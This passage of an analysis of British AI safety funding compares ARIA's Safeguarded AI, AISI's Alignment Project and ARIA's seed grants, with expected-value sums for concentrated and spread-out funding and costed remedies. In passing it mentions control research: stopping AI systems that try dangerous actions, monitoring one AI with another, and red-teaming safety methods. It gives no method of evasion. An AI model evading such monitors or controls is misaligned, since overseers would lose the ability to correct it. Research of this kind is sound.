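| Alignment Project | £27m, partly private and foreign | 60 projects in many fields |
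| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | Small grants on AI security |

Some of this money may appear twice, since AISI leads the Alignment Project and ARIA contributes to it.

Britain's AI safety work as a whole does not rest on one person's judgment. Most of the public money goes to AISI, and much of AISI's work is testing, which Dalrymple thought could never be enough. Within government, Safeguarded AI is the dissenting project. If he was wrong about testing, Britain has lost little by letting him try something else, and the attempt will have been worthwhile if he was right.

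The description fits grants to outside researchers better. Safeguarded AI, the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund total £91 million, and about 65% of that is for Safeguarded AI, which is built on one person's thesis. Including Scaling Trust lowers the share to 42%, and counting the research councils' work on AI safety would lower it further. But the Alignment Project did not exist for the first year and a half after Dalrymple published his thesis, so researchers with other ideas had less funding to apply for.

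ARIA's leaders also had to approve the thesis and the awards, and Ammann has since rewritten the plan. The programme is probably best described as a modest national bet on one person's thesis, approved by people who had no rival thesis to compare it with.

The funders are less independent than the table suggests. Yoshua Bengio, whom ARIA appointed as scientific director of Safeguarded AI, is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the project's grants. AISI took conflicts of interest into account, and its published selection procedure gives the advisory board no part in choosing projects. Even so, a blind spot of Bengio's could affect both programmes.

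Ammann's move into cybersecurity puts the programme alongside much larger efforts. The October package included £60 million for AI-based cyberdefence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, compared with the £22 million ARIA has awarded for cybersecurity. Finding weaknesses is different from proving that a program has none, so the work need not overlap, and the new centre could become the kind of customer that ARIA lacks. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers also promised support for "AI verification", meaning checks on developers' claims about how they built and tested their AI, not formal proof.

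### How the Alignment Project chooses

Applicants to the Alignment Project did not have to accept a particular thesis. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* listed two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, averaging about £450,000 each.

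AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. AISI's "Research Sponsors" judge a short outline of each project.
2. Each shortlisted applicant spends three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor's help.
3. A separate panel reviews the full proposals. Sponsors cannot sit on it, because they might favour the applicants they have helped.
4. A selection board makes the final decision.

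An ARIA director does several of these jobs. AISI's separation of roles makes favouritism harder, but it also leaves the sponsor with no say in the decision, even though the sponsor may understand a proposal better than anyone on the panel.

AISI also requires a proposal to pass all five of its criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. ARIA prefers proposals that "spike", so a director there might choose a team that AISI would have to reject for failing one criterion. AISI's rule prevents some reckless awards, but it probably also excludes some excellent proposals.

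The winners are varied. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives, and what an AI system remembers or forgets, affect its behaviour. A Stanford team is testing a training method that should help developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language. This comes close to competing with Dalrymple's approach, since he wanted a proof checker to do the checking. If ordinary language turns out to be reliable enough, there will be less need for a formal language.

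Nobody has to make the 60 projects fit together, though. AISI recommended projects of four to six months, and a team can complete one as promised without contributing to a larger system. AISI would have struggled to fund anything like Dalrymple's original plan this way.

### One connected programme or three separate projects

Suppose a funder can spend the same money on one connected programme or on three separate projects. The connected programme has three parts, each with an independent 60% chance of working. It is worth 100 if they all work and nothing otherwise. Each separate project has an independent 20% chance of working and is worth 30 if it does.

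| | Connected programme | Three separate projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.6³ × 100 = 21.6 | 3 × 0.2 × 30 = 18 |
| Chance of yielding nothing | 1 − 0.6³ = 78% | 0.8³ = 51% |
| Chance of yielding 60 or more | 22% | 10% |

The connected programme has the higher expected value, and a funder that wants a very large success has another reason to prefer it. But if each part has a 56% chance of working instead of 60%, the programme's expected value falls to 17.6, below that of the separate projects.

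Suppose the connected programme also depends on one premise, such as that people can write models of the world that are both sound and useful. If the premise is false, the programme yields nothing. If the probability that it is true is p, the programme's expected value is 21.6p, which is more than 18 only if p is above 83%. The chance of yielding nothing is still at least 78%, and it is 82% when p is 83%.

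The choice can therefore depend on who estimates p. A director who puts it at 95% gets an expected value of 20.5 and recommends the programme. A critic who puts it at 60% gets 13 by the same calculation and recommends the separate projects. At ARIA, the most influential estimate comes from the person who wrote the plan, who is probably also the most confident about it.

A large agency can tolerate an 82% chance of failure in any one programme. If ARIA had 15 programmes with those odds and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. But a breakthrough in climate research would not make AI safer. Someone who cares mainly about AI safety should want variety within that field, which funding ARIA's other subjects does not provide.

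### What the sums leave out

The example assigns no value to a result where only two parts work, which is too harsh. The chance of exactly two of the three working is 43%. If that result is worth 20, the connected programme's expected value rises from 21.6 to 30.2, and the premise needs to be only about 60% likely for the programme to be worth more than the separate projects. If the premise is certain, the chance of the programme yielding nothing falls to 35%, lower than for the separate projects.

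Something like this has happened at Safeguarded AI. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, but Ammann could still look for another use for the tools. The value of this partial result depends on whether people will use them, which nobody knows yet.

The example also assumes that the funder cannot change course. Suppose instead that it pays in three equal stages and that, if the premise is false, evidence of this appears after the first stage. If the director notices, the rest of the money can go to two of the separate projects, which have an expected value of 6 each. The total expected value is now 21.6p + 12(1 − p), which is above 18 if p is more than about 63%. If the director notices a false premise only half the time, the threshold rises to 77%.

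The power to redirect money is a good reason to accept a riskier plan only if somebody is likely to recognise that the plan has failed. ARIA gives its directors this power but has done less to make sure they use it in time, as the late cancellation of the machine-learning award showed.

The example may also make the separate projects look safer than they are, because their failures may have a common cause. All 60 teams in the Alignment Project could do good work and still make no difference if AI companies ignored them. To spread its risk, a funder has to identify what its projects have in common, which is harder than counting them.

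### What the remedies would cost

Funders have several ways to depend less on one person's judgment. The costs below are rough estimates for a programme the size of Safeguarded AI.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Weakness in Safeguarded AI that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Three short rival theses before approval | £150,000 | ARIA's leaders had one plan to accept or reject |
| Standing critic | £600,000 over four years | The director's closest colleagues shared his central idea |
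| Dated forecasts | Under £100,000 | Faster AI progress led to a late change of plan |
| Mixed panel to review the thesis | £100,000 and about two months | Technical experts could not judge the politics or the market |
| Staged money | Little money, but delays and lost staff | Software work began before the theory was ready |
| A tenth of the budget for dissenting projects | £5.9m | Nobody compared the new mathematics with existing tools |
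| Second director with a rival programme | Up to £59m | The whole programme relied on formal models and proofs |

The first four would together cost less than £1 million, under 2% of the budget. Preventing just one medium-sized mistake would justify the expense.

ARIA could pay three people £50,000 each to write rival theses on how to make AI safe, and its leaders could then ask why Dalrymple's was better. This estimate uses the sum that the government imagined giving the engineer in its flying-vehicle example. Few people will work hard on a plan they expect to lose, but ARIA could partly solve this by promising a small grant for the best losing plan.

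A standing critic would see the programme's confidential reports and write a short memo before each funding call, which the director would have to answer in public. Suppose the premise in the invented example is 70% likely to be true, and a critic raises the director's chance of noticing a false premise from 50% to 100%. The staged programme's expected value then rises from 16.9 to 18.7, putting it ahead of the separate projects. Assuming 100% is generous, but even a quarter of the gain would be worth more than the critic's share of the budget. The critic would also take up the director's time and might grow fond of the programme after a year or two, so ARIA should replace the critic regularly.

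Dated forecasts would help with the problem that the director is the one who estimates whether the premise is true. Before ARIA approves a thesis, the director and perhaps ten outsiders could each give probabilities for 20 claims that can be checked within two years. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so lower scores are better. If a claim proves false, a director who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and a critic who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

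One forecast proves very little about anyone's judgment, but 20 would give ARIA some idea of whom to believe. The main risk is that people will forecast things that are easy to score, such as AI benchmark results, and leave out the things that matter most. A forecast also has no effect unless somebody acts on it, so it works best with a stopping rule.

ARIA could ask a panel made up of a grid operator, a diplomat, a machine-learning researcher and a mathematician to review the thesis once. The director would still choose which projects to fund, which would keep most of the coherence of a single plan. At AISI, by contrast, the panel chooses the projects. Panels tend to favour low-risk ideas, so ARIA could require its panel to publish its objections without giving it a veto.

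Staged funding is harder to get right. A funder that pays for six months at a time can stop quickly, but a team with six months' money can't easily hire a good researcher. In February 2026 the government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. AISI later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned to continue their work with second-round money would have had to look elsewhere. Releasing each stage of funding when a team reaches an agreed result is better than making everyone wait for a new competition.

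Setting aside a tenth of the budget for dissenting projects would leave less money for the main plan. In the invented example, suppose this reduces each part's chance of working from 60% to 58%. If the premise is certain, the connected programme loses about 2.1 points of expected value and the separate projects gain 1.8, a small net loss. If the premise is less than 86% likely, the funder gains on average, because the money it moves no longer depends on the premise.

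The money should go to people who think the director is wrong, and someone other than the director should choose them. For Safeguarded AI, £5.9 million would have paid for about 13 projects the size of the Alignment Project's average grant. One could have modelled a supply chain with ordinary engineering software, and another could have tried to make the same AI controller safe by monitoring it. The ARPA-E evidence is also more favourable to choices that widen a programme.

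### Seed grants and Scaling Trust

ARIA already gets some of this variety from its opportunity seeds, small grants that directors make outside their programmes. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven seeds that Alex Obadia chose in the space he shares with Ammann. One team is studying whether living things can keep a signature in their genomes as they reproduce and mutate. Another wants to have two undersea robots derive a shared secret from the water between them.

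The seeds widen the range of subjects, but they depend on one person's judgment even more than the programme awards do. Under ARIA's published procedure (2024), the director needs only one other reviewer, usually from inside the agency. That reviewer can't reject a proposal, although the chief executive has to approve the final selection. Obadia's eleven projects also share a theme, the verification of physical objects and machines, because he hopes they will help establish a new field.

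ARIA could change this at almost no cost by having directors such as Ammann and Obadia choose a third of each other's seeds. Directors already swap proposals that raise a conflict of interest.

Scaling Trust, Obadia's main programme, adds more variety. ARIA wants its tools for AI agents to be open-source, and the agents will compete in an "Arena" while opponents try to defeat them. New teams can apply at any time, and ARIA makes awards every quarter, partly to fill gaps that existing projects have exposed. Obadia can therefore respond to bad news by funding something different, which Ammann has had much less room to do.

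Scaling Trust is related to Safeguarded AI but doesn't compete with it. Obadia wants agents with different owners to cooperate safely, whereas Dalrymple wanted to get useful work out of one powerful system that nobody could trust. If formal world models prove useless, Scaling Trust could still succeed, but it wouldn't solve Dalrymple's problem. The programmes also share some ideas. For example, one of Obadia's theory projects is about "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

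A true rival would be a second director who tried to solve Dalrymple's problem without formal proof. ARIA's structure allows this, since it has already launched a second programme in another of its spaces, on brain interfaces. But a second full programme would double the cost for slightly less than twice the chance of success. If each had an independent 18% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 33%. Splitting £59 million between them would be worse, because Dalrymple's calls needed nearly all of it and neither director could have afforded a connected plan on that scale.

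A contest would cost much less. For its AI Scientist call, ARIA funded 12 projects with deliberately different technical approaches to find out how well AI could plan and run experiments. ARIA could do the same for AI safety by giving several teams the same AI agent and the same job. One team would rely on formal proofs, another would study what happens inside the model, and a third would use a second AI model to monitor the first. The Red Team from the cybersecurity call could then attack all three.
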